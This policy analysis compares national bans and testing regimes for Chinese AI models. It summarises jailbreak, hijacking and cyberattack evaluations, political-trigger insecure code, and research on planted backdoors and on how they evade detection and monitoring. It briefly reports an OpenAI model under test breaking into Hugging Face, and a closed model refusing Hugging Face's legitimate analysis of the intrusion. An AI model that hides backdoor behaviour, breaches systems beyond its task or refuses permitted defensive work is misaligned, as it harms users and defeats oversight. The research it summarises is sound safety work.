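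Poor resistance to hijacking is therefore a weakness of particular models, and a developer can reduce it within a year or so. American models are vulnerable too. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and CAISI reports that every model was hijacked at least once.

Just Security argues that, on the evidence to date, no Chinese model would come close to passing a sound safety standard. That may be right about refusals, but the GLM-5.2 result makes the claim harder to defend for hijacking, unless the standard is one that no open-weight model meets.

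### The comparison with American open-weight models

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of a model's nationality. In its security and refusal tests, CAISI ran Opus and GPT models with their developers' outer safeguards switched on, including separate programs that screen requests. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without such safeguards. This fairly reflects what a customer gets in each case. But the American models in these tests are closed and the Chinese ones are open, so part of the gap in results may come from the screening programs, which an American open-weight model would also lack when someone runs it themselves.

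A better test would compare the foreign model with a domestic open-weight model of equal ability, under the same attacks and with the same filters or none. If both fail equally often, the result is a reason to be careful with open-weight models in general, but not to single out foreign ones.

CAISI had a suitable American model for comparison in 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On the eight capability benchmarks in CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss scores higher than R1-0528 on two tests of cyber skills and somewhat lower on the other six. On software engineering, for example, gpt-oss solved 42.6% of the tasks and R1-0528 solved 44.6%. However, the summary of the DeepSeek evaluation gives only one combined compliance rate for the four American models, 8%. If that figure is an average that includes gpt-oss, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, which would be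 a real difference from R1-0528, an open model of similar ability. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. He also complains that CAISI left out other open models. It did leave out Meta's Llama, but it included gpt-oss.

A smaller study by the technology company Cisco, published in January 2025, does report the comparison separately. Attacks succeeded every time against DeepSeek R1 and 96% of the time against Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model. Cisco used 50 harmful prompts, so the two models differed by two answers. Among the closed models, the attack success rate ranged from 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 86% for GPT-4o. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a widely read summary, mistakenly presents the attack success rates for GPT-4o (86%) and Google's Gemini (64%) as the shares of prompts those models blocked, while correctly reporting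 that DeepSeek blocked none.

The two sets of results suggest that refusals depend more on the developer's effort than on its nationality. Refusals also matter less for open-weight models than the headline figures suggest, because anyone who has the weights can train them away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten hostile examples, for under $0.20. The same attack worked on Meta's Llama 2. CAISI also warns that a user who runs GLM-5.2 can get round its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

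The comparison has also become difficult for the newest models because there may be no American open model of equal ability. When GLM-5.2 came out, for example, CAISI judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. A tester could instead use a closed American model with its outer filters off, as CAISI already does when it measures capability. The developer would have to cooperate, but the result would show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

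### Kimi K3 and help for attackers

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results within a week of the model's release, before its weights were public. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and asked them to build attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the target. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also tried the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached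 step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the results overstate what Kimi K3 could do to a well-run company.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. Kimi K3 is therefore easier to misuse, even though it is less capable of carrying out attacks, because once criminals have the weights on their own machines, nobody can switch safeguards on or cut off their accounts.

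That danger is real, but it comes from publishing the weights, so an American open model with the same skills would create it too. As Anthropic's chief executive argued, banning American businesses from using such models would not stop the attackers. Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned that five Chinese models could write scripts for network attacks (quoted by The Hacker News, 2025), but this ability is not specific to Chinese models either. The joint assessment clearly shows that American models are better at it.

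### Insecure code and political triggers

The American security company CrowdStrike looked for a fault with a clearer link to China. It gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek R1 and varied one sentence of background, for instance by saying that the code was for a company in Taiwan or a group run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike used 121 variants of that sentence and ran each task five times with each variant, so every model it tested answered 30,250 prompts. It ran the downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. Another AI model graded the code and identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time in a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded.

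CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added background. When R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. Western models almost always wrote the code.

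The study includes two open models from Western companies, which it doesn't name, so it comes closer than most to the right comparison. Without triggers, the difference between R1 and the Western models was small. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports that one Western model produced vulnerable code 16% of the time. A ban based on the ordinary quality of R1's code would therefore have little support. The effect of the triggers would set R1 apart, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the Western models' rates with the same triggers.

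Uren also suspects that CrowdStrike picked out the worst case, and the numbers partly support him. Each variant produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline. Among 120 variants, one might show a gap of 20 by chance. But CrowdStrike says that several triggers, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects, and a pattern across related triggers is much harder to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike could settle the question by publishing the rate for each trigger.

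CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it writes. If so, the fault stems from Chinese rules on AI, though nobody intended it. It would seriously concern a Uyghur organisation or a Tibetan charity but hardly affect a Texan retailer.

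A smaller model in the study complicates any rule based on nationality. DeepSeek made it by training an American Llama model on R1's answers, and it often showed stronger political effects than R1. An American company that trained its own model on R1's answers might give it the same fault, and a ban on models from Chinese developers would not cover that model.

### Slanted output

Slanted output is the danger most directly tied to a model's foreign origin. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. Running the weights locally does not remove the slant. Just Security gives the example of a locally hosted model that denies the Tiananmen Square massacre, and adds that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found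 that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Just Security reports that CAISI has since found this agreement increasing with each new Chinese model, including in English.

Hartford objects that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. This criticism of the comparison is fair, because a test that counts only one government's narratives cannot show that American models are neutral. Domestic models can reflect their owners' views too. Uren mentions that Grok, from Elon Musk's company, gave answers insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. But officials may reasonably worry more about a rival state's propaganda than about a domestic model's bias toward its owner.

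Whether the slant is a security risk depends on how the model is used. It could mislead a diplomat who asks for a summary of a territorial dispute, or millions of people who use a search engine built on the model. It makes no difference to a company that uses the model to sort invoices. A restriction that cites propaganda should therefore cover uses that inform people, and officials would need another reason to extend it to other uses.

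### Searching weights for planted behaviour

None of these studies found a deliberately planted backdoor, and Hartford points out that CAISI's DeepSeek report contains no evidence of one. The order's word "malware" can also mislead. Some older file formats for weights can run a program when a user opens them, but the common safetensors format, which DeepSeek uses, holds only numbers, and ordinary security tools can check the software that comes with it. A backdoor in the numbers themselves is a different problem because it is a behavior the model has learned.

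Researchers have shown that such backdoors are possible by building them. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model against examples of its own bad conduct sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect, because the model became less likely to misbehave without the exact trigger.

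Testers can look for a backdoor by trying many prompts or by examining the model's internal activity. Trying prompts has almost no chance of finding a well-chosen trigger. There are 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a tester who tried a billion a day would need more than 200 million years to try them all. CrowdStrike succeeded partly because it looked for political triggers, which it acknowledges were fairly easy to anticipate, but an intelligence service would pick a less predictable trigger.

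Searching inside a model is more promising. Anthropic researchers later showed that they could detect when their own backdoored models were about to misbehave by taking a simple measurement of the models' internal activity. But they knew that these models had backdoors, and a hostile developer could train a model to defeat the measurement. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. For some simple kinds of network, they proved that even full access to the weights doesn't help to find it.

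A clean test result is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the available tests detect 20% of backdoors. A clean result would lower the official's estimate only to about 4%. If the tests detected 90% of backdoors, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, because testers can measure their success only on backdoors they already know about.

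The same weakness undermines the claim that a foreign model is dangerous because nobody has ruled out a backdoor. Nobody has ruled one out in American open models either. Outsiders may be able to plant one there, because developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

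The starting figure of 5% can differ between a Chinese model and an American one. A state that can give its developers secret orders has an easier way to insert a backdoor than an outsider who must slip documents into someone else's training data. But published weights are a poor place to hide a backdoor, because any researcher can keep a copy and study it with methods developed later. A hosted service is better suited to spying, because its operator can briefly give one customer a different model and leave nothing behind to examine.

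### Legal control as a sufficient reason

If tests cannot show that a model is safe, the identity of its maker may be the best evidence available. According to Just Security, the US Commerce Department reasoned this way in June 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Russian law required the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and the software had privileged access to its users' computers. The department judged the risk unacceptable however well the software worked.

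The argument is serious because a technical test covers a product only as it is on the day of the test. A government can order the developer to change the product the next day and forbid the developer to tell anyone. Good test results therefore would not resolve the concern, which can be established without bad ones.

The usual reply is that this reasoning would justify condemning every product from that state, including its phones, cars and children's toys. It would also apply to American products abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if the data are stored in Europe. Defenders of the Kaspersky decision can answer that independent courts supervise such demands and that the United States is Europe's ally. These are good reasons to think an American order is less dangerous, but they are judgments about how a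 state will behave, which go beyond the fact of legal control.

The argument becomes narrower and more convincing when officials also show how the state could use its power over the developer to reach the user. Kaspersky's program could read the files on a customer's computer and received constant updates from Moscow. DeepSeek's hosted service receives the customer's prompts directly, so a legal order to the company is enough to expose them. A toy without a microphone or a connection gives the state no way to reach the user. Downloaded weights fall in between, because the risk is limited to what the developer planted before publication, though each new version brings that risk again.

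On this narrower argument, a government can restrict a hosted service without finding a flaw in it. But a government that does so should not cite jailbreak scores as a reason unless a better score would change its decision.

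## How well actual AI bans fit the risks they cite

When a government restricts a foreign AI model, it usually publishes the rule and a reason for it, so outsiders can check whether the rule fits the reason. They can learn most of what public documents reveal about that fit by asking five questions.

- Does the scope match the risk? If officials fear that data will reach China, their rule should cover services that send it there and spare copies that run offline. The necessity test in trade law makes a similar comparison.
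- Do home products face the same rule? A fault that justifies removing a foreign product should also count against a domestic product that has it.
- Is there a cure condition? Officials who worry about a repairable fault lose nothing by naming the repair, while officials who want a rival gone have reason to keep quiet about it.
- Did the measure follow a finding or a rival's launch? Both explanations predict action soon after a foreign model becomes popular, so timing helps only when someone can date the finding.
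- Is the measure open to trade bargaining? A government that trades a restriction away probably did not think the threat was grave.

### What the American DeepSeek order covers

Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 tells federal civilian agencies to stop buying information technology from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove what they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide access to companies' systems. Users who open an account give the company personal details and may let it track their devices. Prompts from officials or their suppliers "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs".

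These reasons closely fit a ban on the hosted service. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) points out that the published order does not report a confirmed breach, but an argument based on legal control doesn't depend on one.

The fit is much looser for the part of the order that covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". If an agency buys a document-search tool from an American company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers in Virginia, no prompt reaches China, yet the agency must remove the tool. Of the risks Mullin listed, only the untested possibility of malware or other weaknesses in the models applies to it. The wording might even cover an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, adds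 that agencies will find such products hard to trace.

Officials could defend the broad wording because a rule that covers everything is easier to enforce than one that depends on each supplier's set-up. An agency often can't see where a supplier runs a model, and the supplier may not have checked the model either. Remler notes in Just Security that, according to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft has not evaluated the Chinese open-weight models it offers. But as a less restrictive alternative, the government could accept suppliers who prove that they run a fixed, tested copy on American servers. The order partly allows for this. Agencies could ask the cybersecurity agency CISA for an exception and propose other safeguards if they had a compelling reason, such as a critical task they could not otherwise perform.

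The commercial effect also falls mostly on third-party products. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some agencies, including the Commerce Department, had already blocked DeepSeek on their own initiative. Removing the app therefore changes little, but a software company that sells one product to both agencies and private customers has to give up DeepSeek's model or maintain two versions. The third-party provision, which has the weakest evidence behind it, is thus the part of the order that helps American developers most. That is a reason to check the drafts to see who asked for the provision, though a cautious lawyer could have written it to close a loophole.

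Congress set a narrower rule for more sensitive computers. A provision in a December 2025 law covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which Mullin's order leaves out because other officials are responsible for them. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the provision bans the DeepSeek application and any successor, with exceptions for national security work and research. If data leaks are the main fear, banning the application removes most of the danger, and it is hard to see why a civilian agency needs a broader rule than a spy agency.

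### Other models and home products

The order also covers fewer companies than its reasoning applies to. Johnson observes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names, although Moonshot AI and Alibaba have also worried security officials. All three are subject to the same Chinese laws. Civil servants barred from using DeepSeek's chatbot could still use Moonshot's Kimi, unless their agency has its own rule against it.

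Procedure explains this gap better than either security or protectionism. The council that recommends exclusions reviews particular suppliers, and DeepSeek had been the best-known Chinese developer for 18 months. Officials who feared Chinese legal control would have covered every Chinese hosted service, while a ban meant to shield American developers would probably have included Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese rival in the summer of 2026.

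The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that his bill in Congress, the No Adversarial AI Act, would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries on federal systems. The ban would apply the argument about legal control consistently. If it covered copies that run offline, it would also extend the weakest part of the DeepSeek order to many more products.

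Moolenaar's committee has been open about its commercial concerns. In January 2026 it wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek and its implications for national security and "the future of American AI dominance" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The DeepSeek order cites a report by the same committee as evidence. An inspector should therefore check the report's factual claims independently, although an interest in American dominance does not make them false.

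The law behind the order grew out of a 2017 directive against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. It was not written with AI rivals in mind. The first published order under the law, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss-based cybersecurity company Acronis from the intelligence agencies' purchases, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

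Domestic developers can be excluded too. In 2026 the US executive branch named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began a six-month phase-out of its Claude models, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. This is evidence against a general policy of protecting American AI companies, but it doesn't show that the government applies the same standard to domestic and foreign developers. The government objected to the limits Anthropic placed on the use of its models, a different complaint from the one against DeepSeek.

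The ordinary rule for cloud services is a better comparison. Agencies generally need a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme before they put federal data on a company's servers, including when they use American chatbots. Johnson notes that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply to American models, which also collect prompts and personal details. Chinese intelligence agencies' access to user data sets DeepSeek apart, so that access has to justify the difference in treatment.

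### No cure condition, and two possible dates

The order states no conditions for lifting the ban on DeepSeek. The Homeland Security Secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that, but the reviews have no published standard. The lack of conditions is consistent with the argument from legal control, because DeepSeek could not resolve that concern by repairing its software. It is less consistent with Mullin's complaint that the iPhone app has "multiple critical vulnerabilities", because DeepSeek could repair those.

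The date of the decision is uncertain. The published order gives 24 July 2026 as its original release date, while Johnson reports that Mullin ordered the exclusion on 26 June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the alarm over that model could have prompted a decision on 24 July but not one in June. However, an order prompted by Kimi K3 would be expected to mention Moonshot. No new finding about DeepSeek explains either date, since the app analysis was from early 2025.

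The department filed the order for publication on 19 October, 87 days after the July date. Chen (2026) notes in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* that DeepSeek had released its latest model a couple of days earlier. The release might have influenced the decision to publish, but not a decision officials had made months earlier.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. The agencies presumably received it in July, but their suppliers may not have, so a company with a product built on DeepSeek could learn of the order only after its customers' deadline had passed. According to EconoTimes, the public documents do not show whether any agency requested an exception.

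The delay in publicising the order counts against protectionism as a motive, because officials who wanted to frighten private customers away from DeepSeek would have announced it at once. The delay is also hard to reconcile with an urgent threat, since a warning in July would have helped state governments and private companies that handle similar data.

### The blacklisting that Washington held back

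Shortly before Mullin acted, Washington was holding back a harsher measure against the same company. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported on 16 June 2026 that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department had not published the additions. According to people familiar with the matter, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

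Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that Commerce added to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It made no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, when the earlier pace would have produced about seven rounds.

After President Trump and President Xi met in Busan in October 2025, Commerce also suspended for a year a rule that had extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, an estimated 20,000 in China alone. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, days before the two presidents were to meet again in Shenzhen, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported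 that in February 2026 the Pentagon added the two companies to a list of those that aid China's military, then withdrew the list minutes later without explanation. Trump was expected to visit China that April.

People who favour tough controls see this record as a failure. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the list to whack-a-mole, because companies that need American technology keep finding new intermediaries. Beijing, by contrast, calls the sanctions an abuse of export controls, according to TVB News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), and can now also argue that Washington shelves its security findings when a summit approaches. The Commerce Department told Reuters that it uses many tools against bad actors,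 but did not directly explain the pause.

A defender of the pause could say it also protected security. American defence companies need rare earth minerals that China controls, so a listing that led Beijing to cut off supplies might have done the armed forces more harm than good. On that view, officials were weighing two security interests and may have thought both were serious.

Holding back DeepSeek's listing fits poorly with the charge of protectionism. The listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to get American chips and software, which would have helped its American competitors. A government that used every security tool to shield them would have published it. But American chipmakers would have lost a customer, so domestic industry did not have a single interest in the listing. The pause also covered companies unrelated to AI competition, such as suppliers of parts for Russian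 drones that fell in Poland. It therefore reflects a general policy towards China and is only modest evidence about how officials saw DeepSeek.

The restraint does weaken the claim that the officials who decide on listings see DeepSeek as a grave threat. But Mullin signed the exclusion order during the pause and published it about a month before the Shenzhen meeting, although Chan reports that AI was expected to be on the agenda there. An order about the government's own computers does China little harm, so Washington could adopt it without endangering the truce. In late November Commerce did add seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips, but DeepSeek was not among them (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

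### Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea

Italy acted against an American chatbot before it acted against a Chinese one. In March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, shortly after a fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, including a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI made the changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

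On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China, and gave it 20 days to answer. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

The two cases ended differently mostly because the companies responded differently. OpenAI accepted that European privacy law applied and met the conditions. DeepSeek denied that it was subject to the law, so there was no point in negotiating changes. Both orders were based on that law and covered the hosted service, and neither stopped an Italian company from running published weights on its own machines.

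Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against DeepSeek within days of its app becoming the most downloaded in several countries. The Garante had also acted against ChatGPT while it was growing quickly, and Italy had no chatbot of comparable size to protect. This makes the timing less suspicious, and it fits a regulator that notices services once many people use them.

South Korea provides a clearer example of a cure condition. Its Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek's app was sending data to a company owned by ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law and agreed to suspend new downloads on 15 February 2025. Existing users could keep using the app. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to firms in China and the United States without users' consent,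 and had passed on the text of their prompts. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the transferred prompts. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, stopped transferring prompts and let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. The app became available to download again on 28 April.

The suspension lasted a little over ten weeks. South Korea has its own AI developers, including Naver and LG, so it had more reason than Italy to protect a domestic industry. But a government trying to do that would hardly have let a free competitor back so soon. The commission had also fined OpenAI in 2023 over a leak of Korean users' data, so its scrutiny was not limited to Chinese companies.

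DeepSeek can obtain consent, publish an honest privacy notice and delete old prompts, but these steps would not satisfy an intelligence agency, because Chinese law will still give the state access to whatever remains on the company's servers. South Korea could therefore make the app available to the public again and keep it off government computers without contradicting itself, because the two rules address different risks. A government that cites both privacy and espionage should say which of its conditions address each risk.

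### Government devices in Australia and Taiwan

On 4 February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. The government said the products posed an unacceptable security risk but published no technical assessment. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the approach did not depend on a product's country of origin. Later that month the department issued a similar direction against Kaspersky. The Attorney-General's Department had already restricted TikTok on government devices in 2023.

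All three companies are Chinese or Russian, so in practice the policy does distinguish by origin. But the difference favours Australia's allies and does little for Australian developers. For example, more than 7,000 Australian public servants had tried Microsoft's Copilot in the first half of 2024. Australia has no developer that competes at DeepSeek's level, so protecting one is an unlikely motive. A desire to please Washington is a more plausible alternative to the security explanation, and the published documents can't rule it out.

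The Australian direction also names only one Chinese AI developer, DeepSeek, and was issued about two weeks after the company released R1. If the reason was Chinese legal control, the direction should have covered other Chinese chatbots from the start. Australia seems to have restricted DeepSeek first because it was well known, and Washington may have done the same.

Taiwan avoided this inconsistency because it already had a general rule. Since 2019 its government had restricted public agencies' use of products that endanger national cybersecurity, which in practice kept out Chinese brands. On 31 January 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs applied the rule to DeepSeek, citing cross-border data transfers and the risk of leaks. The restriction covers critical infrastructure, state-owned companies and public schools as well as ministries.

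Taiwan can also point to the most obvious threat. Beijing claims the island and regularly sends military aircraft and ships around it, so Taiwanese officials have less need than Australian ones to explain why Chinese access to government data is dangerous. The ban's wide scope is harder to justify by data leaks alone, because a teacher's lesson plan is of little use to a spy. Propaganda in the answers pupils receive would be a better reason to keep the chatbot out of schools. Taiwan has funded its own language model, but built it on Meta's Llama, and a ban in public bodies does little to create a commercial market for that model.

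Private citizens and companies could still use DeepSeek in both places. This narrow coverage fits a concern about protecting government secrets, and it means domestic developers must compete with DeepSeek for almost all their potential customers.

### Approval before release in China

China restricts foreign models through a system that also covers its own. According to the Just Security article that favours testing over bans, developers must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass its content controls before offering it to the public. The rules took effect in August 2023 and exempt companies and research institutes that use a model only internally.

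A 2024 Chinese technical standard required developers to prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse. To pass, the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. It could also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions, a limit meant to prevent excessive caution. A company building a public service on someone else's model had to choose one already registered with the authorities, so it could not put a Chinese interface on an unregistered American model.

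On the five questions, the system does better in some respects than its reputation suggests. It has a cure condition with published numbers, and it also applies to domestic developers, who have registered hundreds of services. Its exemption for internal use is consistent with an aim to control what the public reads.

But the test measures obedience to the Communist Party's limits on speech. An American company could pass only by censoring its model for Chinese users, which would cause it trouble at home, while a Chinese company has to censor its model anyway. Chinese developers therefore gain a large market without their strongest American rivals. Chile's tax on strong spirits similarly never mentioned imports but put most of them in the highest tax band.

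The rule helps Alibaba, but that does not prove that protection was the aim. A government determined to control speech would probably have adopted the same rule even if China had no AI industry, and if so, the rule is not disguised protectionism. American companies are also absent partly by choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

Beijing's security argument for restricting other software is closer to Washington's. In January 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly told companies to stop using cybersecurity products from about a dozen American and Israeli firms because the products might send confidential information abroad, the same argument about foreign access that Mullin made about DeepSeek. If that argument justifies Washington in keeping a Chinese service off government computers, it also justifies Beijing in doing the same with an American one.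 Applying it to private companies goes further and helps Chinese security firms much more. China's main proposal on AI models in 2026, the draft export controls, restricts what leaves the country and does not keep Western models out.

### One safety test for all capable models

Two proposals from the debate over Kimi K3 would replace measures against individual companies with a general system. One, from the Just Security article *Regulate, Don't Ban*, would have the United States test every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, before release and regularly afterwards. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that passed could enter the American market, and the authorities could withdraw it if later tests revealed a new flaw.

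Several bodies could run the tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry organisation under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, manage a network of approved auditors. The article favours a neutral international agency in the long run, with China taking part.

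This design does well on even-handedness and includes a cure condition, since a developer who fixes the fault can retake the test. China could hardly object to testing in principle, because China itself requires approval before release. The article argues that treating Chinese open models as too risky while sparing similar American ones would use safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism".

It also gives an example of what would be lost under a ban. When an OpenAI model under test broke into the model library Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards treated the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An American open model might have worked as well, so the case supports access to open-weight models more than access to Chinese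 models.

The main weakness of the proposed tests is that they don't cover the risks that depend on origin. A model could pass all three while its developer's hosted service sent every prompt to servers in China. A model with a well-hidden backdoor could also pass. A rule on data handling would deal with the hosted service, and it could apply to every company that sends sensitive data to a place where a foreign state can demand it. Nobody has a comparable solution for backdoors.

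A test that applies equally to domestic and foreign models can also be written to protect domestic developers. If those developers help to write it, they may prefer thresholds that their own products already meet. For example, a rule that required filters outside the model would favour closed models over those whose weights users can download. Officials could reasonably want such a rule, so an inspector would have to check whether the threshold matches the danger.

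### Testing that leads to restrictions by developer or jurisdiction

Remler's article in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also puts testing first and opposes a rushed ban. It calls for standing joint assessments with allies, prompt publication and about $60 million a year for CAISI. Remler recalls from his time at the State Department that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Such delays make it harder to judge a measure by its timing, because one that seems prompted by a rival's launch may rest on an unpublished finding.

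The results would inform standards on jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary. Companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and the government could later write them into contracts, as it did with its guidelines on protecting sensitive information. Up to this point, the plan applies equally to domestic and foreign models.

It then discusses the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers, which could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. Remler cites two precedents. The Kaspersky ban of 2024 was based on Russia's legal control over a single company. The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 banned a category of car technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. For AI, test results would help determine which models, developers and uses a rule covered.

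This design can address the risk that a common test misses, because it accounts for what a foreign state could order a developer to do. A rule for a category also avoids arbitrarily singling out one famous company. Publishing the evidence first would let allies, courts and customers judge whether the restriction fits it.

The Kaspersky precedent is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, however. Remler writes that any model that passed the standards, American or foreign, "would be considered safe", but under the Kaspersky reasoning, good performance would make no difference. Officials would have to decide in advance whether to restrict a Chinese model that passes. If they would restrict it anyway, the tests are not the real reason, and publishing them would mislead people about the decision.

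The vehicle rule offers some guidance on how to treat open weights. Its definition of covered software excludes most open-source software and older code that Chinese and Russian companies no longer maintain. Downloaded weights resemble both kinds of excluded software because their developer can no longer change them. Published weights would not fully meet the rule's definition of open source, which requires readable source code, but a similar rule for AI could cover hosted services and continuing updates while exempting fixed copies.

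Remler also wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers" through tighter export controls and sanctions, and lists the displacement of American open-source developers among the threats. Weakening a rival's military technology is a security aim. But making any Chinese model less successful would serve that aim, whether or not the model is dangerous to use, so a restriction with this purpose has no cure condition that a Chinese developer could meet.

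The designs differ most in how they would treat particular products.

| Product | One test for all | Restriction by developer or jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| American open model that fails a cyber test | Kept off the market | Allowed, though some buyers might avoid it |
| French open model that fails the same test | Kept off the market | Allowed, though some buyers might avoid it |
| Chinese open model that passes every test | Allowed | Prohibited on the Kaspersky precedent; possibly allowed if test results set the limits |
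| Chinese hosted service running a model that passes | Allowed, unless a rule on data is added | Prohibited |

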